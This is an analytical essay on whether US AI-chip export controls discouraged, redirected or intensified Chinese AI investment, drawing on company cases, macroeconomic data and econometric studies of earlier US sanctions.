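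Moonshot has taken the biggest technical risk of the three. Its K3 model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them for each token. Zhou estimates from one distributor's test that renting the chips to process a million input tokens and generate a million output tokens would cost about $17.70. Moonshot's real costs will differ, but it clearly didn't design K3 to win a price war. Zhou says Moonshot aims for the best possible performance, while DeepSeek aims for a reasonable profit.

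MiniMax competed on price instead, while Zhipu raised its prices. Zhipu's revenue was higher in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, but lower than investors had expected. The three companies faced the same pressures and each chose a different pricing strategy, but all of them kept competing.

So neither the price war nor the controls were enough to drive every start-up out. The main difference between these three and 01.AI and Baichuan seems to be money. But investors may have backed the three because they already had better models or more promising customers, so we can't conclude that 01.AI would have kept training very large models if someone had given it $500 million.

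These three companies also show that scarce chips don't automatically cause discouragement, although they all raised this money before the November 2026 rule.

### An economy that is short of investment

China's GDP was 4.6% higher in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier. Li (2026), in *China’s GDP expands 4.6% year-on-year in the first nine months of 2026*, gives quarterly growth of 5.0%, 4.3% and 4.5%, against an annual target of about 4.5% to 5%. That would be fast for a rich country, but spending at home is very weak. Retail sales in October were only 0.4% higher than a year earlier (EconoTimes, *China's Fixed-Asset Investment Falls 8.1% Through October*, 2026). Foreign trade grew by 18.8% over the first nine months, helping to keep factories busy.

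Investment in fixed assets, such as buildings, roads and machinery, is falling. The figures below are from Xinhua's *China's fixed-asset investment down 8.1 pct in first 10 months* (2026) and compare January to October with the same months of 2025.

| Type of investment | Change |
|---|---|
| All fixed assets | −8.1% |
| Real estate development | −21.6% |
| Infrastructure | −5.1% |
| Manufacturing | −2.9% |
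| High-tech industries | +4.0% |
| Aerospace manufacturing | +10.2% |
| Integrated circuits (chips) | +13.8% |
| Information services | +20.5% |
| Electronic circuits | +59.6% |

The property slump also hurts local governments, which pay for much of China's infrastructure and used to get a large part of their income from selling land to developers. In *China’s Fixed-Asset Investment Decline Deepens*, Yu (2026) names limited infrastructure funding, along with property, as a reason investment fell further than forecasters expected. A local government short of money may cancel a data centre it still wants, and the cancellation would look like a loss of interest in AI.

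Private money is also harder to get. Households that have lost wealth in property spend less on subscriptions, and companies with weak sales put off buying software. Lee said 01.AI spent nothing on attracting domestic users because it expected consumer products to be hard to sell in China in 2024. Consumer tools sold abroad brought in 20% to 30% of its revenue, he said. He also wouldn't spin off one of its businesses unless outside investors were interested.

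The US government has also made venture funding scarcer. Since January 2025, its rules have barred American investors from backing Chinese developers of AI systems that use very large amounts of compute. A Chinese start-up might therefore cut its training budget because of these rules, even if it has enough chips.

The most successful companies have found investors. Yicai estimated that DeepSeek was worth between 325 billion and 351 billion yuan after its first outside funding round in 2026. But a few leaders can raise money while everyone else is severely short of it, so DeepSeek's high valuation is little help in judging whether a weaker start-up gave up or ran out of money.

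### Why a slow economy can increase spending on technology

When property and infrastructure shrink, the government needs growth from somewhere else. *China's GDP expands 4.5 pct year on year in Q3* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that "new growth drivers" contributed more than 40% of growth in the first three quarters, or at least 1.8 of the 4.6 percentage points. High-tech manufacturing grew by 14.3%. As the state news agency, Xinhua has an incentive to emphasise good news, but the figures show money and output moving towards technology.

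Chinese officials might subsidise AI and chipmaking to offset the property slump even if the United States had never restricted exports. The slump is therefore another possible explanation for the state chip funds, alongside older industrial policy and escalation. A bank might also lend to a chip factory simply because it no longer wants to lend to property developers.

So the slowdown can reduce private spending on AI while increasing state spending, and neither change has to be a response to the controls.

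Timing doesn't help to separate the effects of the slowdown from those of the controls. China's property slump began in 2021, the first broad chip controls followed in October 2022, and both have continued since. The effects of the price war are easier to distinguish because it began later and has had distinct rounds.

### Which way each cause misleads

The table below lists eight of the behaviours that help to distinguish the four responses. Each entry shows which response the effects of a price war or a slow economy could be mistaken for, even if the controls had changed nothing.

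| Behaviour | Price war | Less private money | More state money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on chips | Discouragement at start-ups, escalation at large platforms | Discouragement | Escalation |
| Prices paid for scarce chips | Escalation, as cheap models attract users | Discouragement | Escalation |
| Idle capacity | Escalation, as chips are busy with cheap requests | Discouragement, as customers buy less | Discouragement, where officials build too much |
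| Cash held back | Escalation, as losses use it up | Supply constraint, as firms save in case they can't raise more | Little effect |
| Frontier training attempts | Discouragement at start-ups | Discouragement | Escalation |
| Hiring | Redirection, as start-ups turn to applications | Discouragement | Escalation |
| Time horizon of investments | Discouragement | Discouragement | Escalation |
| Research on efficiency | Supply constraint | Supply constraint | Little effect |

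Less private money usually makes Chinese companies look more discouraged than they are, so studies of start-ups will tend to find discouragement. Studies of chip factories and state-backed data centres will tend to find escalation, because more state money usually makes China look more determined to race than it is.

Idle capacity is an exception, because overbuilding by local governments can look like giving up.

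Research on efficiency is especially hard to interpret. According to DeepSeek (2026), V4.1-Flash needs a quarter as much high-bandwidth memory as its predecessor to store text it has already processed. A developer that couldn't get enough memory would want this, but so would one that wanted to undercut its rivals. DeepSeek had both motives, and used the savings to cut its prices.

### Comparing companies

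One useful comparison is between developers that face the same price war but have different access to chips. The November rule makes this possible because it affects some start-ups, such as Moonshot and MiniMax, more than others. An observer could compare these two with start-ups of similar size that train on chips inside China and sell to similar customers.

Suppose the exposed companies cut their training compute by 50% over the next year and the others cut theirs by 20%. The price war and the slow economy affect both groups, so they could explain about 20 percentage points of the exposed companies' cut. The other 30 would probably come from the loss of foreign compute. If both groups cut by the same amount, the rule would be a less likely cause.

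The comparison would tend to understate the rule's effect, because the recent rise in Chinese rental prices for B300s suggests that the supposedly unaffected start-ups suffer too. It would also mislead if the exposed companies already differed in some relevant way, such as having more foreign customers or being better at raising money.

Even a clear result wouldn't show that the exposed companies had given up, since a chip shortage would also make them train less. Their hiring would help distinguish the two explanations, because a shortage alone doesn't stop a company from recruiting researchers. In September 2026, DeepSeek advertised 150 engineering positions, which suggests that money wasn't holding it back. The advertisement mentioned new systems and new needs, so some of these engineers may work on products rather than model training.

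Comparing large companies with start-ups would help less, because they differ in money as well as chips. But a large company can show what a chip shortage does when money is plentiful. Ganglani also reports a delay to Tencent's next model, which neither the price war nor the slow economy explains well.

### Comparing industries

Another approach is to compare investment in AI and chips with investment in technologies that the Chinese government also favours but the United States doesn't restrict. If the slow economy and industrial policy explain the chip drive, investment in both groups should be growing at about the same rate. If it is growing much faster in AI and chips, the controls are a more likely cause.

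The 2026 figures are inconclusive because the result depends on which industry chips are compared with. Investment in chip manufacturing grew 3.6 percentage points faster than investment in aerospace, which would suggest a small extra push behind chips, but almost 46 points more slowly than investment in electronic circuits.

Neither aerospace nor electronic circuits is a very good comparison. Aerospace has faced US export restrictions for decades, so it may have had the same kind of push. Electronic circuits include the boards that chips sit on, and the worldwide AI boom has increased demand for them.

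Batteries would be a better comparison, because chip controls affect them much less and the government has supported them for years. China's output of lithium-ion batteries rose by 39.5% in the first three quarters of 2026, and its output of industrial robots by 29.1%. These figures measure output, so we can't compare them directly with the 13.8% rise in chip investment. But batteries and robots, like solar panels and electric cars, are Chinese industries that grew quickly without such controls.

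A single year of data is also too short. Chip investment could be growing at the same rate as battery investment today and still have accelerated after 2022, if it had been growing more slowly before. The comparison needs annual investment figures for both industries, starting well before the controls, and must account for money moving between them. If officials cut battery subsidies to pay for chips, the investment gap between the two industries would overstate China's extra effort.

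## What did earlier US restrictions do to Chinese firms' research?

Economists have compared restricted Chinese companies with similar unrestricted ones, though mostly under US controls older than those on AI chips. The United States restricted exports of certain goods to China in 2007. It began adding Chinese organisations to its Entity List in 1997 and has added most of them since 2018. If losing American technology usually led Chinese firms to do less research, or more, that would help indicate how they respond to losing AI chips.

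*Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) reports that Huawei spent 101.5 billion yuan on research and development in 2018, the year before the United States put it on the Entity List, and 161.5 billion in 2022. Its research spending grew by about 12% a year over that period, down from about 19% a year from 2015 to 2018. The increase looks like racing harder, while the slower growth could look like giving up. Growth often slows as companies get bigger, so neither figure shows what Huawei would have spent without US restrictions. Researchers need a comparison to estimate that.

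### The 2007 rule on goods with military uses

In June 2007 the Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring licences for certain civilian goods if the exporter knew, or should have known, that the Chinese buyer had a military use for them. Many American firms, especially smaller ones, couldn't tell which customers had ties to the army, so they avoided any sale that might get them into trouble.

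The bureau's draft of the rule covered 77 product groups. After public comments and a review, the bureau dropped 18 of them and controlled the other 59. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported any of the 59 before 2007 with firms that had imported some of the 18 but none of the 59. Both sets of firms bought goods that American officials had considered restricting, so they should be more alike than two sets of importers picked at random.

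The method, difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed. In an average year before 2007, about 12% of the firms applied for a patent. Suppose that this share later rose to 20% in the affected group and 17.2% in the comparison group. (These two later figures are invented, but the gap between them matches the study's result.) The affected firms gained 8 percentage points, but the comparison firms gained 5.2 points without losing access to anything, because patenting was growing all over China. Subtracting the second gain from the first leaves the effect of the rule:

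(20 − 12) − (17.2 − 12) = 2.8 percentage points

The subtraction removes any permanent difference between the two groups and anything that affected both equally, such as national economic growth. It gives the right answer only if the groups would have followed parallel trends without the rule. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether the trends were parallel before the rule. Liu and colleagues found that they were, for both research spending and patents.

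| Outcome for firms that had imported controlled goods | Change relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|
| Imports of the controlled goods from the United States | −89.5% |
| Imports of the controlled goods from all countries | −55.4% |
| Research and development spending | +49.1% |
| Patent applications | +41.3% |
| Patent applications related to the controlled goods | +65.1% |
| Number of inventors applying for patents | +30.4% |
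| Sales | −3.4% |
| Capital | −5.7% |

The firms lost most of the controlled goods, couldn't make up the loss by buying elsewhere, and did more research even though their sales fell slightly. This looks like mild escalation. Their capital also fell, which suggests that they may have funded some of the research by spending less on buildings and equipment. That would make their response partly redirection. Most of the additional patent applications covered other subjects, so the firms seem to have changed their products more broadly instead of only trying to replace the missing parts.

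The 49.1% rise in research spending is less solid than the patent results. When Liu and colleagues paired each affected firm with a very similar unaffected one, the patent results held up but the rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant. About two-thirds of the firms had reported no research spending before 2007, so the percentage combines firms that started doing research with firms that expanded it, and it depends on how the formula treats zeros. A simpler measure, the share of firms doing any research, rose by 3.6 percentage points from 32%.

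The comparison could also mislead if something other than the controls favoured the controlled goods. When the bureau decided which products to drop, its first criterion was how useful each was to the military. After its 2006 science and technology plan, the Chinese government may have given more support to militarily useful products than to others. Liu and colleagues check for the effects of state ownership, market concentration and China's entry into the World Trade Organization, but not for differences in subsidies.

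They also studied Chinese manufacturers that supplied the same kinds of goods to the affected importers. These suppliers' patent applications related to the controlled goods rose by 361%, but from only about 0.02 applications per firm a year. The increase of about 0.07 comes to one additional application a year for every 14 suppliers.

The suppliers didn't significantly increase their research spending or their patenting on other subjects, so they may have redirected existing research towards goods that customers could no longer import. The data may include too many firms that succeeded, because the tax records that identify the suppliers begin only in 2014, and a firm that developed a good substitute after 2007 was more likely to be selling it by then.

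### Patents of firms on the Entity List

The Entity List restricts firms much more than the 2007 rule did. American suppliers need a licence to sell almost anything to a firm on the list, and in most Chinese cases the bureau's default policy is to refuse.

In *Technological Decoupling?*, a 2024 World Bank working paper, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues identified 182 sanctioned Chinese firms in a worldwide patent database. They matched firms added to the sanctions list between 2013 and 2019 with unsanctioned firms in the same sector that had similar patenting records, then compared how patenting changed in the two groups. They measured patents in logarithms, so a coefficient *b* means a proportional change of about e^b − 1.

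| Group and outcome | Coefficient | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctioned firms, patent applications | −0.104 | −9.9% |
| Sanctioned firms, applications weighted by quality | −0.151 | −14.0% |
| Sanctioned firms, international applications | −0.171 | −15.7% |
| Sanctioned firms with earlier US collaborators, applications | −0.206 | −18.6% |
| Sanctioned firms without them, applications | +0.444 | +55.9% |
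| Unsanctioned firms in the same technology fields, applications | −0.069 | −6.7% |

Sanctioned firms applied for fewer patents, and those patents were of lower quality, measured by how often later inventors cited them. A second method, which accounts for firms joining the list at different times, gives a larger fall in applications, about 24%.

Firms that had previously worked with American inventors account for the entire fall. The 55.9% rise among the other firms comes mainly from firms that began filing patents more regularly. Among firms that filed at least one patent in a given year, those without American collaborators showed no significant change. Sanctioned firms also had fewer American inventors per patent after they were added to the list.

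This pattern suggests a supply constraint, here on expert partners rather than chips. If the sanctions had simply discouraged firms, those without American partners should have cut back too. But firms with American partners may also have relied more on American components, so losing collaborators may not fully explain the difference.

Firms with more patenting experience were also less affected. Patent applications barely fell among firms in the top tenth of their industry by past patents, compared with a fall of about 15% among the rest.

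Cao and colleagues then looked at fields linked to the sanctioned technologies by patent citations. Patenting fell in fields that build on the sanctioned technologies and rose in fields that the sanctioned technologies build on. (The paper's conclusion swaps the two, but its introduction and results both give them this way.) They estimate that a field would file about 5% more patents if 10% of the citations it receives come from sanctioned fields, and about 5% fewer if 10% of the citations it makes are to sanctioned fields. The rise could mean that sanctioned firms looked for Chinese sources of knowledge and parts, as the importers' suppliers apparently did after 2007. It doesn't appear clearly in international or high-technology patents, so it is weak evidence of progress at the frontier.

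### Research budgets of firms on the Entity List

Research budgets are better evidence than patents of what managers wanted to do. Budgets can change within months, while patents measure the results of research, sometimes years later.

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, found that being added to the Entity List raised a firm's research intensity by 16.58% in the following year. Research intensity is research spending divided by a measure of the firm's size, such as assets or sales. Hu and colleagues attribute the rise to government subsidies, changes in inventories and a greater willingness to take risks. But they found little or no improvement in the firms' innovation output, and in some cases a decline.

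*The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* reports a more positive effect, finding that sanctioned firms increased both patent applications and research inputs between 2017 and 2022. The gains were mainly at firms with tougher competition and higher production costs, which had more reason to innovate.

A rise in research intensity doesn't necessarily mean more research. Suppose a company with assets of 200 spends 10 on research, an intensity of 5%. If its assets shrink to 188 while its research budget stays the same, its intensity rises to 5.3%.

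Hayakawa and Yang matched sanctioned companies traded in Shanghai or Shenzhen with similar unsanctioned ones, using data from 2015 to 2022. In the year the US sanctioned a company, its assets fell by about 6% relative to its match, but its research spending did not change significantly. Government subsidies rose by about 23%.

A 6% fall in assets would raise research intensity by only about 6.4%, so it can't fully explain the result of Hu and colleagues. They also found that research spending itself rose. Hayakawa and Yang object that Hu and colleagues don't account for how the US government chooses its targets. But the fall in assets that Hayakawa and Yang found disappears when they use another method, and they follow companies for only one year after the listing. They also count a listed firm's affiliates as sanctioned, even though the licence requirement didn't automatically apply to them.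 Including companies that had lost little or nothing would make any real effect harder to detect.

Hayakawa and Yang found that the effects depended on how strictly the bureau reviewed licences. Companies that could still hope for a licence built up their inventories, probably because they feared tighter rules. Those facing a presumption of refusal received more subsidies. Research spending stayed about the same in both groups, but perhaps only because of the stockpiles and subsidies, which can't protect it indefinitely.

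### Smaller firms that stay in business

A firm may want to maintain its research but no longer have the revenue to pay for it. In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) studied the finances of 149 sanctioned firms between 2012 and 2024. The three work at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. Over the five years after listing, revenue was on average 58% lower than it would otherwise have been, employment 33% lower and total assets 36% lower.

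The effects grew with time. Revenue was 35% lower after one year and 82% lower after five, although the five-year figure comes only from firms listed before 2020.

Albertson and colleagues found no significant effect on solvency, and concluded that sanctions shrink firms without generally forcing them out of business. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the study couldn't include firms that collapsed within two years of being listed. It covered only the 149 of 1,227 Chinese entries on the list that had enough data, including at least three years of accounts after the listing.

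These losses also make research intensity, the share of revenue spent on research, harder to interpret. If a firm's revenue falls by 58% and its research budget stays the same, its research intensity rises to about 2.4 times its old level. This may simply happen because the firm loses customers faster than it dismisses researchers, though outsiders might see it as determination. Albertson and colleagues found that employment fell more slowly than sales, which fits this explanation.

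The losses are much larger than in Hayakawa and Yang's study, which found no significant change in total income. One likely reason is that Albertson and colleagues include private companies, which can't raise money as easily as listed companies and may get less help from the state. Albertson and colleagues also cite a study of Russian firms after 2014 in which sanctioned companies' revenue and capital rose, apparently because the government compensated them with subsidies, contracts and loans.

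### Why the results differ

| Study | What the US restricted | Years of data | Main result for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Goods | 2000–2013 | More spending and more patents |
| Cao and colleagues | Firms | 2006–2021 | Fewer and less-cited patents |
| Hu and colleagues | Firms | 2013–2022 | Higher research intensity, little or no gain in output |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Firms | 2015–2022 | No significant change in spending |
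| Albertson and colleagues | Firms | 2012–2024 | Not measured, but much less revenue to pay for it |

The difference between restricting goods and restricting firms probably matters most. After 2007, an importer lost access to a few products but could still buy other American equipment and work with American engineers, so it had both a reason and the means to do more research. A firm on the Entity List has at least as strong a reason to do research but fewer means. Cao and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because firms that had depended on American partners did worse and the others didn't.

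Spending and output can also move in opposite directions. A subsidy may pay for research that a firm wouldn't have thought worthwhile, or for laborious work on replacing a part that it used to buy. This work may be essential to the firm's survival, but it produces few new inventions. Hu and colleagues found higher research intensity with no gain in output, which is what we would expect if firms were trying harder and getting less for their effort.

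Patent counts are an uncertain measure of output. Liu and colleagues count utility models, a weaker kind of patent that Chinese examiners check less thoroughly, while Cao and colleagues leave them out. Hayakawa and Yang mention a Chinese patenting boom from 2007 to 2011, during which makers of telecommunications equipment and computers were especially likely to file patents for strategic reasons. Electrical machinery was one of the two largest categories among the goods controlled in 2007 but not among those the bureau dropped, so the boom may have raised patenting more in the affected group. The boom probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because the patent results held in a comparison that accounted for each firm's industry, and patents that examiners later approved increased too.

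The decline in Cao and colleagues' study may partly reflect business decisions. A sanctioned firm that expects to sell less abroad has less reason to pay for foreign patents, even if it does as much research as before. This could explain why international applications fell more than total applications.

Another problem is that the US government doesn't pick firms at random. Before the list expanded in 2018, firms that were eventually listed averaged 81 patent applications a year, compared with 14 for other Chinese firms in the database. Hayakawa and Yang found that more productive and more heavily subsidised companies were more likely to be listed. Such companies might have increased their research faster than others anyway, in which case a study without good matching would wrongly attribute the difference to the sanctions.

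Matching reduces this bias but may leave out the most important firms. In Cao and colleagues' matched sample, the sanctioned firms averaged only 31 applications a year, and their totals varied far less than in the full group, so the sample probably excludes the largest firms. Huawei, for example, is hard to match because no unsanctioned Chinese company resembles it.

The studies also disagree about which firms respond. Private companies drove the increase after 2007, though the sample included few state-owned ones. Hu and colleagues found a larger effect at state-owned companies. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, a conference poster, reports that Chinese competitors and suppliers of sanctioned firms also innovated more, especially state-owned ones. If the response has shifted from private to state-owned companies since 2007, government policy may have become a larger part of it.

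These studies offer little evidence that US restrictions generally discourage Chinese firms from doing research. The clearest decline is in patents among firms that lost American partners, and none of the three studies of research spending finds that it fell. There is stronger evidence that firms try harder, but it comes mainly from research on the 2007 rule and from measures that subsidies or shrinking assets can inflate.

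### Do these results apply to AI chips?

Some writers already apply results like these to current controls. *How US Trade Sanctions Fueled China's Innovation Surge* (Blanding and Wen, 2026) warns that restricting critical technologies can encourage the breakthroughs the restrictions are meant to prevent. Jaya Wen is one of the economists who studied the 2007 rule. *US China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CEPA, similarly concludes from earlier studies that US pressure appears to be accelerating Chinese innovation. Applying the earlier results to AI chips is risky because chips differ from the earlier cases in several ways.

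A manufacturer that lost an imported part in 2007 could hire engineers to design a replacement, probably using equipment it already had. An AI developer can hire researchers too, but they need the restricted chips to run their experiments. The same increase in willingness to do research would therefore lead to less additional research by AI developers.

AI chips are also unusually hard to replace in large numbers. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), Chinese companies like Huawei had 5.3% of Nvidia's production capacity in 2025, and this will probably drop to 2.2% in 2027. The closest parallel to the suppliers in the 2007 study would be Chinese chip designers, who can file more patents but still depend on SMIC's crowded factories to make their chips.

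Chipmaking equipment has been easier to replace than American goods were after 2007, when Chinese importers couldn't fully replace them from other countries. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) found that US measures reduced American chip exports to China, while the European Union, Japan and Singapore exported more chipmaking equipment. Easier substitution reduces the harm to Chinese chipmakers, but it also gives them less reason to develop their own tools.

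The response to the 2007 rule grew over the following six years, which is a long time in AI chips. A Chinese firm that took six years to copy a machine part could probably still sell it, but a chip designer that had just matched Nvidia's 2020 A100 in 2026 would be several generations behind. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* argues that export controls have rarely stopped technology from spreading eventually, and that there is little evidence that a performance gap they create will last. The gap could still be large over the next few years, which is the period that most worries people who expect very capable AI soon.

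The loss of American collaborators explains much of Cao and colleagues' result, but it probably matters less for AI developers today. American inventors contributed to about a third of the patents that Chinese applicants obtained through the main American, European and international systems between 2002 and 2012, but their share has since declined. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) linked 6.4 million Chinese patents to 38 million scientific papers through shared phrases, and describes a growing reliance on China's own science.

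The average effect on knowledge may hide large effects in particular fields, though. *Sino-US S&T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined cross-border patent applications in more than 39,000 technology fields from 2015 to 2020. It found no significant effect overall but substantial harm in a limited number of fields. These fields tended to rely heavily on basic science, and American strength tended to be concentrated in them, with China close behind. AI research fits that description fairly well, but advanced chipmaking fits it less well because China is further behind.

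Even with good data, it would be hard to repeat these studies for the October 2022 controls, because the AI boom began almost immediately afterwards. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* found that American companies affected by the controls increased their research spending and patenting more than a comparable group did. This was possibly because they were selling AI chips in a booming market, so the increase doesn't show that losing Chinese customers made them more innovative. A study comparing Chinese AI developers with, say, Chinese machine-tool makers could similarly attribute the effects of enthusiasm for AI to the controls.

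### From firms to a country

Difference-in-differences measures how restricted firms changed relative to others, which can be very different from how China's total research changed. Suppose two rival Chinese firms employ 100 researchers each, and the United States sanctions one of them. If 20 researchers leave it for its rival, the firms have 80 and 120. The method would show a relative loss of 40 researchers, although China still has all 200. Albertson and colleagues suggest that some customers may also have switched to unsanctioned suppliers, in which case part of the 58% loss of revenue went to those suppliers.

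The error can also go the other way. If the government responded to the sanction by paying for 30 extra researchers at both firms, the method would show no effect, although China would have 60 more researchers. Hayakawa and Yang say their own result may have this problem, because the wider conflict with the United States may have changed research at both sanctioned and unsanctioned companies. The problem is worse for AI chips because the 2022 controls apply to buyers throughout China, so almost no serious Chinese AI developer is left unaffected for comparison.

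Researchers could correct for this if they knew how the controls affected the comparison firms, but the evidence conflicts. Cao and colleagues found that unsanctioned firms in the same technology fields filed 6.7% fewer patents. If all the firms in their main comparison group had a drop that large, the true fall for sanctioned firms would be about 16% instead of 9.9%. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* found that Chinese competitors of sanctioned firms innovated more, which would require the opposite correction.

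## Can anyone estimate what China would have done without the controls?

To measure what the export controls changed, we would need to know what China would have done if it could have bought American chips freely since October 2022. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, so researchers usually estimate it from something similar that the policy didn't cover. The studies of earlier US restrictions used unrestricted Chinese firms, but the chip controls apply to buyers throughout China, so researchers would need to use another country.

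### No similar country escaped the controls

In 2022 China had several companies that could train large AI models, a government that had planned since 2017 to lead the world in AI, and its own chip designers. The only other country with AI companies of comparable size was the United States, which imposed the controls. If China's AI spending later grew faster or slower than Britain's or South Korea's, the controls might be the reason, but so might something else specific to China, such as its property slump.

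Comparing China with its own past doesn't solve the problem, because stockpiling distorts purchases of chips as it did purchases of chipmaking tools. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) report in *Whack-a-Chip* that Chinese firms stockpile whenever they expect new restrictions. Suppose a company uses 100 new chips a year but, expecting a ban, buys 150 the year before it and 50 the year after. Its purchases fall by two-thirds, even though its demand and use stay the same.

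It is also hard to say how severe the controls were at any given time. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that the 2022 rule relied too heavily on limiting how fast chips exchange data, a speed manufacturers could easily adjust, and underestimated how far developers could get with large numbers of weaker chips. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on the H800, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with that rule. A study that assumes China lost access to good chips in October 2022 would therefore measure the effect of a much weaker restriction than it claims to.

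Smuggling makes the severity even less certain. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compares customs records for 2024 and 2025, in which China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Its highest estimate of all the chips smuggled through 2025 is more than five times its lowest. Without knowing how many chips got through, we can't say how large a shortage Chinese companies were responding to.

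The export controls may change again soon. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, considers whether Washington will bargain them away or enforce them strictly, and predicts something in between. A single estimate of how China responds to "the controls" would therefore average over quite different policies.

The United States can't serve as an unaffected comparison either, because American companies also react to the controls. Nvidia can sell some of the chips it would have sold in China to American buyers, and American labs may speed up or slow down depending on how close they think China is.

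### Why an average of other countries would fail

When no single place is similar enough, economists sometimes combine several, a method called synthetic control. They weight the other places so that their average closely matches the affected place before the policy. Any gap that opens afterwards is the estimated effect. Economists have used this method to study how California's 1988 tobacco-control programme affected smoking. They excluded states with large tobacco programmes or tax rises of their own, which left 38, and a weighted average of five of these closely matched California's cigarette sales before the programme.

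The method normally requires weights that are at least zero and add up to 1, so an average can't exceed its largest member. This is a serious problem for China. Suppose that in 2022 the United States had 100 units of AI compute, China had 40 and every other country had 5. (All these figures are invented.) To match China, the United States needs a weight *w* such that

w × 100 + (1 − w) × 5 = 40

which gives a *w* of about 0.37. The synthetic China is more than a third American, and almost all its compute comes from the American part.

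Suppose that a few years later the United States has 400 units, the other countries have 10 each and China has 100. The synthetic China has about 154 units, so the controls appear to have reduced China's total by 54. But if 50 of the American units exist only because American companies got chips that Chinese companies couldn't buy, the United States would have had 350 units without the controls. The synthetic China should then have had about 135, which lowers the estimated loss to 35. The other 19 units, about a third of the apparent loss, came from the American gain.

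Researchers could match growth rates instead of levels, which would let them use smaller countries. But several countries where AI investment grew quickly are unsuitable. Malaysia's data centres grew partly by serving Chinese customers, so its growth partly reflects the Chinese effort researchers want to measure. The Netherlands and Japan introduced their own controls on chipmaking equipment, and much of the Middle East has needed American licences for advanced chips. If researchers excluded such countries, as the California study excluded states with their own programmes, they would have few left.

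There are also only a few years of relevant data to match, because companies had hardly begun to spend heavily on large language models before October 2022. Many different mixtures of countries would therefore fit China's past about equally well but give different predictions for 2026.

### Copies of open-source code around four US decisions

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* is a narrower study that avoids some of these problems by looking at weeks instead of years. It uses data from GitHub, a website where programmers share code in collections called repositories and can make a personal copy, or fork, of someone else's repository to adapt it. The study counts forks around four US decisions: the CHIPS and Science Act of 9 August 2022, the first broad chip controls of 7 October 2022, the expanded controls of 17 October 2023 and the further rules of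 2 December 2024.

It takes the week before each decision as the starting point and compares developers it associates with China with those it associates with the United States. It does this separately for repositories related to large language models (LLMs) and for others. The purpose of the second group is to remove changes that affected all programming. If D is the change in forks since the starting week, the full comparison is

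(D for China, LLM − D for US, LLM) − (D for China, other − D for US, other)

Forks (copies) of LLM repositories rose by 0.143 per repository per week in the Chinese group, or one extra copy of each repository every seven weeks, and by 0.012 in the American group. The gap between the two groups, 0.131, was largest around the export controls, as we would expect if chip restrictions contributed to it. The 0.131 figure is for LLM repositories alone, before subtracting the gap for other code.

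The weakest part of the study is how it decides where developers are. It assigns every fork made in the first 18 hours of the day (hours 0 to 17) to China and every later one to the United States. If these hours are in Coordinated Universal Time, which GitHub uses, the "Chinese" group includes forks made during the whole working day in Europe and India and the morning in New York.

This matters because the study subtracts numbers of forks instead of comparing percentages. Suppose developers around the world make one fork an hour, so 18 a day count as Chinese and 6 as American. If worldwide interest rises by half, the Chinese group gains 9 and the American group gains 3, even though every country reacted the same way. The actual Chinese increase was about 12 times the American one, so the Chinese group's longer hours probably don't explain all of it. But they could easily explain part of it,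 and so could enthusiasm for LLMs in Europe or India.

The dates raise further doubts. The CHIPS Act mainly subsidised American chipmaking, so a response to it is not a response to losing chips. The week before 7 October 2022 was mostly a national holiday in China, so activity would have recovered afterwards even without export controls. Subtracting the change in other repositories should remove most of that recovery, so the full comparison is preferable to the gap of 0.131. If the study follows developers for five weeks after the December 2024 rules, it also includes the release of DeepSeek's V3 on 26 December, which gave Chinese developers a separate reason to copy LLM code.

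The study also finds that after the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers published more papers, relative to Americans, on ways to use less compute, such as compressing models or running them on phones. It measures this by the difference in the number of contributions from each country, not by their share of all AI research, so the measure would also have risen if Chinese AI research had simply grown faster in every subject.

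Even if every result is right, the study can't show whether Chinese developers were trying harder, how much China spent on AI or how much it wanted to lead. Copying a repository takes a few seconds and no advanced chips. A developer would copy someone else's model if it had given up on training its own, was short of chips or had moved into applications. An ambitious lab might copy the same code to learn from it. The results are evidence that developers paid more attention to open models, which the study describes partly as redirection.

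### A similar problem in the Cold War

Political scientists had the same difficulty with American and Soviet defence budgets. In the 1930s, the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson began describing arms races with equations in which each country's spending rises in response to its rival's. Critics thought budgets depended more on domestic momentum, because officials usually start with last year's budget and add a little.

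Charles Ostrom tested the two explanations against each other in 1977, in *Evaluating Alternative Foreign Policy Decision-Making Models*. He compared an arms-race model of US defence spending with one based on how the organisations that prepare the budget behave, and found that neither was clearly better.

A simple example shows why such tests are difficult. Suppose the American budget is 100, the Soviet budget is 80, and both grow by 5% a year. An American government that adds 5% every year out of habit will spend 105 and then 110.25. A government that always spends 1.25 times as much as the Soviet Union will spend the same amounts. Even with decades of such data, nobody could tell which rule the American government was following.

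The two governments' spending differs only when the rival changes course for its own reasons. If Soviet spending reaches 84 and then stays there, the first government still raises its spending to 110.25, while the second stops at 105. China's rising AI and chip budgets pose the same problem, because older plans and a reaction to Washington would both produce growth. A better test needs a sudden change that affects some Chinese companies much more than others and that the companies didn't cause.

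### A test based on the November 2026 rule

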